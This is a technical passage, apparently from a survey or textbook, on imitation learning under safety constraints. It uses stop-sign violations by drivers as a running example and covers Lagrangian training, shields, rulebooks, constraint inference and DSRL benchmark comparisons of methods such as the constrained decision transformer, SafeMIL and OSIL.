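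$$\text{maximize}\;\;\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]\quad\text{while keeping}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, $C(\tau)$ is its total violation cost, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces and $\kappa$ is the limit. If each rolled stop has a violation cost of 1 and a drive passes 20 stop signs, $\kappa=1$ allows one rolled stop per drive on average, or 5% of approaches.

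Because demonstrations often come without rewards, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) keeps the limit but replaces the return with the ordinary cloning loss, so that the policy stays as close to the demonstrators' as the limit permits. The paper proves that a policy's return falls short of the demonstrators' by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the divergence between the two policies. The bound is weak when nearly all demonstrators break the rule, because a compliant policy must then differ greatly from theirs.

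If a constraint allows rolling through up to 5% of stop signs, a policy that maximizes return will use the full 5% when rolling saves time, even if every demonstrator stopped. A policy that imitates will roll only as often as its demonstrators did, up to the limit, so the constraint has no effect if they rolled 2% of the time.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train under a limit is to turn it into a penalty and adjust the size of the penalty along the way. The quantity to maximize becomes

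$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]-\kappa\big)$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ is the multiplier. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy for the current $\lambda$. The second measures the policy's average violation cost and updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]-\kappa)\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a "learned price of constraint violation". At the balance point, either the policy is exactly at the limit, or $\lambda$ is zero and the limit does not affect the policy.

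Reaching that point can be difficult. Suppose that the reward is the number of seconds saved and that a rolled stop saves three. The best policy always rolls when $\lambda$ is below 3 and always stops when it is above 3. Rolling and stopping are equally good only when $\lambda$ is exactly 3, so a policy that rolls 5% of the time can be optimal only at that value. In training, the multiplier rises past 3 while the policy rolls and falls below 3 while it stops, so the policy can swing between always rolling and always stopping.

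Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace such swings to the update rule. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, so it reacts late. Adding one term for the current excess and another for how fast it is changing, as industrial controllers do, damped the swings in their simulated robot tasks. *LOCU* (2026) reports that training remains sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and the step sizes. In its test with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of controller settings kept the policy fairly steady near its limits.

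If a policy trains only on recordings, these swings make the final policy depend on when training stops. They don't cause any violations during training, because the policy isn't controlling anything yet.

### The stop-sign case

For imitation, the solution has a simple form. Among all policies that meet the limit, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrators (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) is

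$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{demo}}(a)\,\exp(-\lambda\,c(a))$$

where $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrators' policy and $c(a)$ is the violation cost of action $a$. Suppose 99.5% of drivers roll and the limit is 5%. The odds of rolling must fall from 199 to 1 to 1 to 19, which means dividing them by $199\times 19=3{,}781$. This gives $\lambda=\ln 3{,}781\approx 8.2$.

The factor $\exp(-\lambda c)$ is an exponential weight of the kind used in reward-weighted regression, with $\beta=1/\lambda\approx 0.12$. So for a single decision, the constraint leads to the same policy as weighting with the right $\beta$. Like weighting, it adds no data, so the effective sample size is still about 55 out of 10,000.

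The constraint adds a target level. When 30% of drivers roll, the multiplier for a 5% limit is only 2.1. If an engineer reused that value as a fixed weight on a dataset where 99.5% roll, the resulting policy would roll 96% of the time. The Lagrangian method finds the right value for each dataset, although not always quickly. Starting from $\lambda=0$ with $\eta=1$, and retraining the policy fully after each update, ten updates reduce rolling from 99.5% to 23%. With $\eta=20$, the first update overshoots to $\lambda=18.9$, and the policy practically never rolls. Lowering $\lambda$ to the correct value of 8.2 then takes about a dozen more updates, because each update is proportional to the policy's distance from the limit, which was 94.5 percentage points at the start but is at most 5 once the policy is under the limit.

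The choice of divergence matters when nobody demonstrated the right action. If every driver rolled, the formula above gives a full stop zero probability for any $\lambda$. The cloning loss measures the divergence in the opposite direction, and minimizing it with a 5% limit on rolling produces a policy that avoids rolling 95% of the time. But neither the loss nor the constraint favors a full stop over turning off before the sign or parking at the roadside, since nobody demonstrated any of these and none counts as a violation.

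### Consequences beyond the recorded action

A constraint can also account for future violations. Approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h breaks no rule, but once the car is too close to stop in time, a violation is unavoidable. Constrained methods usually train a second network, called a cost critic, to estimate the total violation cost that will follow if the policy takes a given action and then continues to choose its own actions. The penalty applies to this estimate, so it discourages the fast approach as well as the rolled stop.

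The labels in return conditioning also cover the rest of the trajectory, but they are based on what the demonstrator went on to do. If a driver brakes early and then rolls through a stop sign out of habit, the label marks the early braking as part of a bad approach. A critic trained for a policy that does stop would rate the early braking as good.

The critic has to evaluate actions that may be rare or absent in the recordings. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting extrapolation errors as a central problem for any method that learns from a fixed dataset. If hardly anyone braked early, the critic's estimate for early braking is largely a guess, and the policy may move toward actions the critic underestimates.

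### What a limit on the average permits

A policy can meet an average limit of 5% and still exceed 5% in some situations. In the earlier example, 60% of drivers roll at quiet crossings, 10% roll at busy ones, and quiet crossings make up 40% of approaches. The closest policy with an average of 5% uses the same multiplier, about 2.5, at both. It rolls 11% of the time at quiet crossings and 0.9% at busy ones, so most of the remaining violations happen where the habit was strongest. Imposing the 5% limit at each kind of crossing separately requires a multiplier of 3.35 for quiet crossings and 0.75 for busy ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to produce a multiplier for every situation, but notes that such a network can wrongly penalize safe situations that resemble dangerous ones.

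*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes limits on the expected violation cost from chance, state-wise and almost-sure constraints. The differences are large on a drive with 20 stop signs:

| Type of limit | Example | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | On average, at most one rolled stop per drive | 5% of drives could roll through all 20 signs |
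| Chance | At most 5% of drives contain a rolled stop | About 0.26% of approaches, if rolled stops are independent |
| State-wise | At most 5% rolling at every sign | 64% of drives could contain a rolled stop, if these are independent |
| Almost sure | No rolled stops | Only events with zero probability |

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, observed the first pattern in a simulated double pendulum. Policies trained under an average limit satisfied it by favoring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and some individual runs were about as unsafe as those of a policy with no limit. Sauté RL instead adds the remaining allowance to the policy's input and imposes a large penalty once that allowance drops below zero. If a car were allowed one rolled stop, its policy's input would show none remaining after the first. On a simpler pendulum task, every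 test run stayed within the limit. On a harder navigation task, a few did not, because a finite penalty only approximates a strict prohibition.

A limit also applies only to measured violations. Suppose 0.5% of drivers stop fully, 89.5% roll fast enough to be detected, and 10% roll too slowly to ever be detected. The policy closest to this behavior with at most 5% detected rolling divides the other 95% between slow rolls and full stops in the ratio of 10 to 0.5. It meets the limit but rolls through 95.5% of stop signs. False alarms make a limit stricter. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of full stops, a 5% limit leaves no room for real violations.

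### Shields

A shield checks the policy's proposed actions while the policy is in use and replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. A similar method, masking, removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. This corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$, which gives forbidden actions zero probability and keeps the relative proportions of the others. Unlike a limit on average violations, a working shield permits no violations.

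*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) credits Alshiekh and colleagues with bringing shields to reinforcement learning, and lists correctness and minimal interference among the advantages of shields. Minimal interference means that the shield does not change acceptable actions. Both properties depend on a suitable simplified model of the environment.

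The shield has to look ahead. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 32 meters and 4.6 seconds to stop, so a check that waits until the car reaches the line comes too late. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard rule for this. An action is permissible in situation $x$ if, with the safest possible choices afterwards,

$$P(\text{no violation in the next } h \text{ steps}\mid x,a)\;\ge\;1-\theta$$

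where $\theta$ is the tolerated risk. With ten decisions per second, $h$ would have to be at least 46 in the stop-sign example.

A shield needs a rule that a program can check, such as "stop before the line." Someone would have to turn "drive with due care" into distances and speeds before a shield could enforce it.

A shield also needs correct perception. If a policy rolls through stop signs 99.5% of the time and its shield overlooks one sign in 100, the car rolls through about 1% of them. The shield doesn't change the policy, so the policy rolls at its usual rate wherever the shield fails. If training had already reduced rolling to 5%, adding the shield would bring the rate down to 0.05%, provided the two fail independently. They may not, because if the same sign detector labeled the training data, the signs the shield misses may be the ones where training didn't help.

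Finally, there must be a safe alternative. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington et al., 2022) describes a planner for a real car that includes this requirement. A hand-written program generates 50 to 150 possible paths, a safety filter discards the unsafe ones, and a network trained on human driving scores the rest. A path passes the filter only if, after its first part, the car could still continue without a collision. This check relies on a detailed map, detected and tracked road users, and assumptions about what those road users will do.

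The filter covers collisions but not every traffic rule. Speed-limit compliance is an input to the learned score, so its importance depends on how the human drivers treated speed limits. A shield therefore stops the violations its designers specified, but the policy can still inherit others.

Even a correct intervention may leave the policy in an unfamiliar situation. If the policy learned from drivers who never stopped at an empty crossing, it has no examples of setting off again after a shield stops it there. Adding a shield may expose the policy to more drift, which is a reason to train it with the shield on or to add demonstrations that start from a full stop.

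### When rules conflict

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. If a van blocks a lane beside a solid line, the car must cross the line, squeeze past too closely or wait, perhaps for hours. A filter that rejects every recording of a car crossing a solid line would remove the demonstrations of how to pass the van. If separate hard limits forbid crossing the line, squeezing past and staying blocked, no policy satisfies them all, and Lagrangian training would keep raising the multipliers indefinitely.

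*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes an approach used by the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, no outcome is absolutely forbidden. Each rule gives every outcome a score for how badly it breaks that rule, with zero meaning full compliance, and the rules are ordered by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-priority rule. If a car can avoid a collision only by crossing a double solid line, it crosses the line, because the rule against collisions has higher priority.

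The priority order among rules need not be complete. In one example, where an obstacle blocks the lane, getting past it comes first and keeping the path short comes last, but neither staying in the lane nor keeping clear of the obstacle outranks the other. Any way of passing is then better than waiting, but choosing between squeezing past within the lane and crossing the boundary requires ranking lane-keeping against clearance. In plans for a Renault Zoe test car, the path stayed in the lane when lane-keeping ranked higher and crossed the boundary when clearance did.

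Censi and colleagues point out that a speed rule that returns only 0 or 1 gives no guidance once a car has to exceed the limit. They suggest measuring the violation by the time spent above the limit, or by that time multiplied by the excess speed, so that a car that must break the rule breaks it as little as possible.

The obvious alternative to priorities is a weighted sum of penalties, which is what using several multipliers amounts to. If a collision has a weight of 1,000 and a line crossing a weight of 1, one collision is penalized less than 1,001 crossings, so training would favor the collision. Strict priority prevents this, but if clearance ranks above lane-keeping, the car would cross a solid line to gain a single centimeter of clearance. Censi and colleagues' clearance rule limits this effect by returning zero once the car has a set minimum distance, though below that distance every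 centimeter still takes precedence over lane-keeping.

The order of priorities can decide who gets hurt. In another test, two oncoming vehicles appeared 12 meters ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices alone, and that the priorities concerning safety and liability should be written into regulations after an informed public debate.

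"Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks" reports about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production software and estimates that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. It also suggests learning some details from human driving, such as the minimum distance from an obstacle. Because the rules on human safety are hand-written and rank at the top, a bad habit in the data can influence only what those rules leave open. But rolling through a stop sign at an empty crossing endangers nobody, so the system would rule it out only if the stop-sign rule also ranked above whatever it learned from drivers.

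### Learning the rule from demonstrations

Writing 200 rules by hand is a lot of work, and some rules are hard to put into words. Some researchers therefore try to infer the constraints from demonstrations. They reason that if people consistently pass up an action that would have served their goal, a rule probably forbids it.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the goal is known and that people are exponentially more likely to choose trajectories with a higher return. If $F$ is a set of forbidden actions, the probability of the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ is

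$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid F)=\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(F)}$$

provided no demonstration contains a forbidden action, and zero otherwise. Here $Z(F)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over all permitted trajectories. Forbidding something that people would have been likely to do makes $Z(F)$ smaller and the demonstrations more probable. The method therefore looks for the constraint that excludes as much expected behavior as possible without excluding any demonstration.

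In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, the method correctly inferred from their paths alone that something stood in the middle, but it also wrongly marked three other places as forbidden. Such false positives are a general risk, because a behavior can be absent from a small dataset by coincidence. Without some preference for small constraints, the best fit to the data would be to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated.

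For the problem of inherited violations, the opposite error, missing a real rule, is worse. Suppose the drivers' goal is to save time, and the model predicts that 90% of them would roll through a certain stop sign if there were no rule. If 100 drivers all stop, their behavior has a probability of $0.1^{100}$ without a rule and 1 with it, which is overwhelming evidence for the rule. But if just one of them rolls through, the probability with the rule is zero, so the method rejects the rule even though the other 99 drivers stopped.

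Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this requirement and suggest relaxing it so that the method can recognize rules that people usually follow. That would help when violations are rare. But any such method still needs people to break the rule less often than their goals would predict, so it could not infer a rule against rolling stops if 99.5% of drivers make them.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of forbidden actions with a neural network that rates how permissible each action is. Training alternates between finding a policy that does the task within the current constraint and updating the network to rate the demonstrators' actions higher and the policy's actions lower. If both the demonstrators and the policy roll through stop signs, the two adjustments cancel out and the network learns no constraint against it.

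*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists valid demonstrations among the assumptions of this approach, and recent work still makes that assumption. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, start from demonstrations that carry out the task safely. So do Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their method uses a learned model of the environment to generate nearby behavior with a higher reward, then treats that behavior as forbidden because the experts did not choose it. If the demonstrators are drivers who roll through stops, the faster behavior they passed up might be crossing without slowing at all, so the method could learn to forbid that and still permit rolling.

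Even with perfect demonstrations, the learned constraint may differ from the rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover the set of situations from which a failure has become unavoidable. For a stop sign, that includes being 20 meters from the line at 50 km/h. The set depends on the vehicle: a truck that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 48 meters to stop from that speed, so a constraint learned from cars that need 32 meters would let it get too close. Anwar and colleagues did transfer a constraint between simulated robots with different bodies, but the rule was to stay out of a region, and they trained the constraint for that transfer on position alone.

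One response to this problem is to add examples marked as unacceptable, so that the evidence for a rule no longer depends on how often people follow it. OSIL, for example, takes a few marked recordings, such as drivers running red lights, and trains a network to give them a higher total violation cost than recordings from the large mixed set. A constraint can then use this cost, even if most drivers in the mixed set break the rule. SafeDICE, an earlier method, also uses marked examples.

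However, the marked examples help only if the network can compare them with full stops. When 99.5% of the mixed approaches are also rolled stops, only one comparison in 200 is between a rolled stop and a full one. In the other 199, the network can reduce its loss only by finding some other difference, such as the time of day or the weather. Comparing the marked examples with a small set of verified full stops would avoid this problem. Where the rule is already written down, as most traffic rules are, engineers can calculate the violation cost from the rule instead of inferring it from behavior.

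## Simulated control tasks in which every violation is recorded

In a simulator, a program can check every step against the rule, so researchers know exactly how much the demonstrators and the trained policy each break it. A common test bed is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a set of 38 tasks that Liu and colleagues released in 2023. They published a journal version in 2024, and other researchers still use the 2023 results for comparison.

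### Tasks, demonstrators and scores

The SafetyGymnasium simulator provides 21 of the 38 tasks. In 16 of these, a simple robot must reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. In the other five, a simulated body must run as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym adds eight similar tasks with shorter episodes. The last nine are driving tasks in MetaDrive, with three levels of road difficulty and three of traffic density.

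The demonstrators are trained agents. Liu and colleagues used seven constrained training algorithms, including several versions of the Lagrangian method, and raised or lowered the limit on violations during training. The resulting trajectories ranged from very cautious to reckless. They then removed some of those with nearly the same return and violation cost, which left more than 75,000.

These demonstrators are easier to learn from than human drivers. The thinning spreads the data over many levels of compliance, so compliant examples are unlikely to be as rare as in a dataset where 99.5% of drivers roll through stop signs. The agents also acted with some deliberate randomness, so some of their violations are scattered errors, which a clone can average out, rather than shared habits. The learner receives the same observations as the demonstrator, so missing information can't be a cause of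 violations.

The benchmark's compliance score is the policy's violation cost divided by the limit, so a policy at the limit scores 1. Liu and colleagues trained each method for three limits (10, 20 and 40, or twice those in SafetyGymnasium) with three random seeds each, and averaged the results. They scaled returns so that the lowest on record for the task is 0 and the highest is 1.

A policy can score below 1 and still exceed one of the limits. For example, a policy with a violation cost of 17 in every episode scores 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43 against limits of 10, 20 and 40, for an average of 0.99. Single episodes can also go far over a limit, because each limit applies only to the average cost across episodes.

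### Results by type of method

The benchmark compares ordinary cloning with six methods meant to limit violations. The simplest clones only the trajectories that stay within the limit. The constrained decision transformer chooses actions based on a requested return and violation cost. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrangian multiplier to two standard methods for learning from fixed datasets, and CPQ penalizes actions with a high estimated violation cost. COptiDICE reweights the recorded steps so that the resulting policy should meet the limit.

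Each cell in this table gives the average return, then the average violation cost. The last column covers the three driving tasks in the paper's main results.

| Method | Type | SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | MetaDrive (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | No remedy | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.49 / 2.09 |
| Cloning safe trajectories | Filtering | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
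| Constrained decision transformer | Conditioning | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.59 |
| BCQ-Lag | Explicit constraint | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 0.51 / 1.01 |
| BEAR-Lag | Explicit constraint | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.01 / 0.30 |
| CPQ | Explicit constraint | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | −0.06 / 0.05 |
| COptiDICE | Explicit constraint through reweighting | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 0.55 / 2.22 |

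Filtering removed about three-quarters of the violation cost in each simulator. Ordinary cloning scored below 1 on only 7 of the 38 tasks, while filtering did so on 31. The return fell by 26% in SafetyGymnasium, 19% in BulletSafetyGym and 57% in MetaDrive.

How much filtering lowered the return depended on whether the violations had raised it. In a running task with a simulated ant, the return stayed at 0.98 while the violation cost fell from 3.72 to 0.29. In one of the circling tasks, where a robot gets more reward by going closer to a forbidden boundary, the return fell from 0.79 to 0.41.

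The constrained decision transformer had higher average returns than the filter in all three simulators, but it stayed under the limit on only 21 tasks. It went over on all eight tasks that involve reaching goals or pressing buttons, while the filter went over on one. Its average return on those eight tasks was still higher, at 0.47 compared with 0.17 for the filter. Liu and colleagues note that the transformer struggles in complex tasks with much randomness. This fits the theory that return conditioning produces what the user requests only if the environment is nearly deterministic.

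### Where filtering missed the limit

On the three driving tasks in the main results, the filtered clone averaged 1.20, which is over the limit. The excess comes entirely from hard roads with sparse traffic, where it scored 3.25. It scored at most 0.40 on each of the other eight driving tasks.

Liu and colleagues do not explain this result, but inheritance is an unlikely cause. Every trajectory that passed the filter was within the limit, and the clone trained on all the data, including violations, scored only 1.80 on the same task. Drift is more plausible, because the filter left the clone fewer situations to learn from. One failed training run could also be responsible. The published table does not show the spread across the nine runs, and eight scores of 0.3 and one of 27 would give about the same average.

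Filtering also failed on SafetyGymnasium's two circling tasks for a simulated car, with scores of 1.38 and 3.38. Filtering scored 0.84 on an almost identical task in BulletSafetyGym. Liu and colleagues note that SafetyGymnasium's episodes are longer and divided into shorter steps, and suggest that shorter episodes may make training easier. Longer episodes also give a clone more opportunities to drift.

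### Why methods that estimate violation costs go to extremes

The methods that estimate future violation costs had the most erratic results. On the driving tasks, CPQ's policies committed almost no violations, but their average return was slightly below that of the worst recorded trajectory. On a button-pressing task, CPQ's violation cost was 12.5 times the limit. On easy roads, BCQ-Lag's violation cost was 0.47 times the limit in dense traffic and 5.01 times the limit in sparse traffic.

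Liu and colleagues attribute these extremes to errors in the estimates. A method that only maximizes return picks the action with the highest estimate, and adding the same error to every estimate doesn't change which action that is. A method with a violation limit compares the estimate with a fixed number, so the same error can change the result. Suppose the limit is 10. If a policy's true violation cost is 15 and the critic estimates 9, the multiplier falls to zero and nothing discourages violations. If the true cost is 5 and the critic estimates 11, the multiplier keeps rising, and the policy may end up doing almost nothing.

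When a policy can practice in the simulator, the violations it commits correct the critic's estimate. Some of the demonstrators came from Lagrangian training of this kind, and many of them complied well. With a fixed dataset, the policy can't practice, so the critic's extrapolation errors go undetected. Filtering avoids this problem because it uses only the recorded violations in existing trajectories.

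In their paper on the constrained decision transformer, Liu and colleagues also tried changing the data but not the training method. For three methods that maximize return without regard to the violation limit, they removed only the trajectories that both exceeded the limit and had higher returns than trajectories at the limit. On two tasks, this cut the average violation cost of an ordinary decision transformer from 3.58 to 0.97 with no loss of return. For BCQ without a multiplier, the violation cost fell from 4.20 to 0.85, and the return fell by about a fifth. Methods that seek high returns apparently tend not to copy violations that don't increase the return. Behavior cloning would still copy them, so it needs the stricter filter.

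### Making a policy respect the requested limit

On five BulletSafetyGym tasks, Liu and colleagues found that a decision transformer with a requested violation level simply added as an input reached 86% of the highest recorded return, but its violations were 4.42 times the limit. Their constrained version reached 83% with violations at 0.72 times the limit, and filtering reached 71% with violations at 0.39 times the limit.

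One of Liu and colleagues' changes handles requests for a return that is too high for the requested violation cost. During training, they pick a violation cost and a return higher than any recorded trajectory achieved at that violation cost. They then find the highest-return trajectory that stays within that violation cost and add a copy of it, labeled with the values they picked. From these copies, the policy learns to keep to the violation limit and accept a lower return than requested. Without them, the average violation cost rose to 1.54. When the researchers held the requested violation cost fixed and kept raising the requested return, the policy trained without the copies eventually broke the limit, while the policy trained with them stayed within it.

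The second change is that the policy outputs a distribution over actions instead of a single action. Without this change, the violation cost averaged 4.55 across the five tasks, mostly because of one task where it reached 17.53. It averaged 1.30 on the other four.

Boundary-to-Region (2025) is the method by Su and colleagues that filters out trajectories over the limit and relabels the rest to start with the full allowance. With $\kappa$ as the limit, $C_t$ as the violation cost still to come at step $t$ of trajectory $\tau$, and $C(\tau)$ as the trajectory's total, the new label is

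$$C'_t=C_t+\big(\kappa-C(\tau)\big)$$

The constrained decision transformer adds relabeled copies only of the best compliant trajectories, while Boundary-to-Region relabels every trajectory that passes the filter. Boundary-to-Region also changes how the network represents the order of steps.

They compared the method with the earlier ones on all 38 tasks. They also included TraC, a 2024 method that sorts trajectories into desirable and undesirable groups. Each cell again gives return, then violation cost:

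| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| Cloning safe trajectories | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| TraC | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.35 / 0.05 |
| Boundary-to-Region | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.62 |

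Boundary-to-Region scored below 1 on 35 tasks. Its return was 9% lower than ordinary cloning's in SafetyGymnasium, 3% lower in BulletSafetyGym and 71% higher in MetaDrive. Most of the performance loss from plain filtering was therefore avoidable, even though both methods discard the same trajectories.

The relabeling probably doesn't explain the higher return. When Su and colleagues removed it in a test on nine tasks, the return stayed the same and the violation cost rose, often above the limit. A likelier explanation is that Boundary-to-Region can be conditioned on a high return, which lets it imitate the most successful compliant trajectories, while plain filtering imitates all of them, including slow and overly cautious ones. Boundary-to-Region also uses a transformer that takes earlier steps as input, while the benchmark's filtered clone is a small network.

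A simpler way to add a safety margin would be to give the constrained decision transformer a stricter limit than necessary. Su and colleagues tried this and found that the balance between return and compliance became unstable. They attribute the instability to the small number of trajectories whose violation cost is close to any given limit.

They also prove a lower bound on the probability that a trajectory stays within the limit, but it is weak for long tasks. For a task with 1,000 steps, at most one violation per step and a limit of 20, the bound guarantees compliance in only 18% of episodes, even if the policy predicts violations perfectly and the margin in the theorem equals the limit. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

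The three tasks over the limit were the two long circling tasks for a car and a circling task for a simulated ant. According to Su and colleagues, the high-return trajectories in these datasets also have high violation costs, so the datasets contain too few examples of precise driving near the boundary. In *OASIS* (2024), Yao, Cen and colleagues address the mismatch between available and desired demonstrations by using a generative model to synthesize training data closer to the target.

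Both the constrained decision transformer and Boundary-to-Region need a running count of violations while the policy acts, since each violation reduces the remaining allowance. A simulator supplies this count automatically. A car would need an onboard detector, and if the detector missed a rolling stop, the policy would act as though it had more allowance left than it did.

### Wrong labels and missing good examples

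For their main DSRL results, Liu and colleagues assumed that every recorded violation cost was correct. They then relaxed this assumption by relabeling 1%, 5% or 10% of the trajectories with many violations as compliant and highly rewarding. Several methods performed much worse. In SafetyGymnasium, for example, CPQ's return fell and its violation cost rose.

Such errors are particularly dangerous for the constrained decision transformer because its relabeling step selects the compliant trajectory with the highest return. A reckless trajectory falsely labeled as compliant could easily be selected, and training would then repeat it many times. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues discard isolated trajectories with unusually good scores and choose among several trajectories near the best one. This suits occasional random errors, but if a detector misses all slow rolls, the mislabeled trajectories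 are common and don't stand out.

In another test, Liu and colleagues removed the higher-return half of the trajectories with few violations, so nearly all the remaining high returns came with many violations. This dataset resembles a set of driving demonstrations in which the only lawful drivers are slow. In BulletSafetyGym, policies trained on it usually had both high returns and many violations.

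### Learning from a few marked trajectories

Sometimes the data include no violation costs, only a few trajectories marked as unacceptable and a large mixed set. SafeDICE (2023), SafeMIL (2025) and OSIL (2026) are methods for this situation. The simplest alternative is discriminator weighting, which trains a classifier to recognize steps from the marked trajectories and gives similar steps in the mixed set less weight in cloning.

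The version of discriminator weighting in these tests corrects for the violations that are also in the mixed set. The correction requires a value for their share of that set, which the researchers set at one half. If 99.5% of drivers rolled through stop signs, a perfectly trained classifier with that setting would still give a rolled stop about half the weight of a full one, so the policy would roll through 99% of the time.

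SafeDICE, by Jang and colleagues, also starts with a classifier. It subtracts the marked behavior from the mixed behavior to estimate the behavior of compliant demonstrators, including which situations they reach over a whole trajectory. It then uses the resulting weights for behavior cloning. SafeDICE also needs a figure for the share of violations, and it assumes that every trajectory in the mixed set has either a low or a high violation cost, with nothing in between.

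*SafeMIL* instead learns a violation cost by comparing groups of trajectories. One unlabeled trajectory may well be as bad as a marked one, but a large group of them probably contains some good ones, so its average violation cost should be lower than that of a marked group. If a share $g$ of the unlabeled trajectories is good, a group of $K$ contains at least one good trajectory with probability $1-(1-g)^K$. With the group size of 128 used in the experiments, this probability is nearly 1 for $g=0.5$ but only 47% for $g=0.005$. The method then clones the unlabeled trajectories with exponential weights based on the learned violation cost.

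The experiments used six DSRL tasks, each with 50 marked trajectories and 200 unlabeled ones. The table shows how much each policy's violation cost exceeded that of COptiDICE trained with the true rewards and violation costs. "Preference weighting" learns a reward that favors unlabeled trajectories over marked ones and uses that reward as the weight.

| Method | Walker speed | Swimmer speed | Ant speed | Circle | Goal | Button |
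|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 14.7 | 89.8 | 38.5 | 83.4 | 10.3 | −10.7 |
| Discriminator weighting | 18.9 | 118.4 | 44.6 | 84.7 | 15.1 | −15.4 |
| SafeDICE | 6.9 | 142.6 | 41.0 | 65.4 | 11.1 | −11.1 |
| Preference weighting | 9.3 | 60.4 | 25.7 | 4.8 | 11.0 | −15.1 |
| SafeMIL | 1.2 | 10.2 | 0.9 | 39.2 | 5.6 | −10.3 |

Discriminator weighting had a higher average violation cost than ordinary cloning on five of the six tasks, although most of those differences were within the margin of error. SafeMIL did best on four tasks. Its return was within about 5% of ordinary cloning's on the speed tasks and 7% to 14% lower on the others.

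COptiDICE often exceeds the limits even with the true labels, so a zero in this table does not mean compliance. In the DSRL results, its violation cost was 8.6 times the limit on the same circling task and 7.6 times on the swimmer task. On the button task, even ordinary cloning had fewer violations than COptiDICE.

### OSIL

The same team then developed OSIL for mixed sets with every level of compliance. Burnwal and colleagues train a network to assign each step a violation cost between 0 and 1. They compare short segments, usually five steps long, from the marked and mixed sets. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned total for a segment, discounted slightly for later steps, the model's probability that the marked segment $\tau_N$ is worse than the mixed segment $\tau_U$ is

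$$P(\tau_N\text{ worse than }\tau_U)=\frac{e^{\hat C(\tau_N)}}{e^{\hat C(\tau_N)}+e^{\hat C(\tau_U)}}$$

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, the probability is 88%. Training raises the probability for every pair, even though some mixed segments are as bad as the marked ones. Burnwal and colleagues argue that this works because mixed segments are better on average. A second term in the loss makes the network represent steps from the same segment similarly. Without it, the policies had higher violation costs overall.

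With $Q$ as the cost critic for this learned violation cost and $x_0$ as the starting situation, the policy minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(a\mid x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[Q(x_0,\pi(x_0))]$$

The first term is ordinary cloning, and the second penalizes expected violations. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows when the policy's opening actions score worse under the critic than the recorded ones. If they score worse by 1 in every case, $\lambda$ is 2.7 times its base value, and if they score better by 1 in every case, it is 0.37 times.

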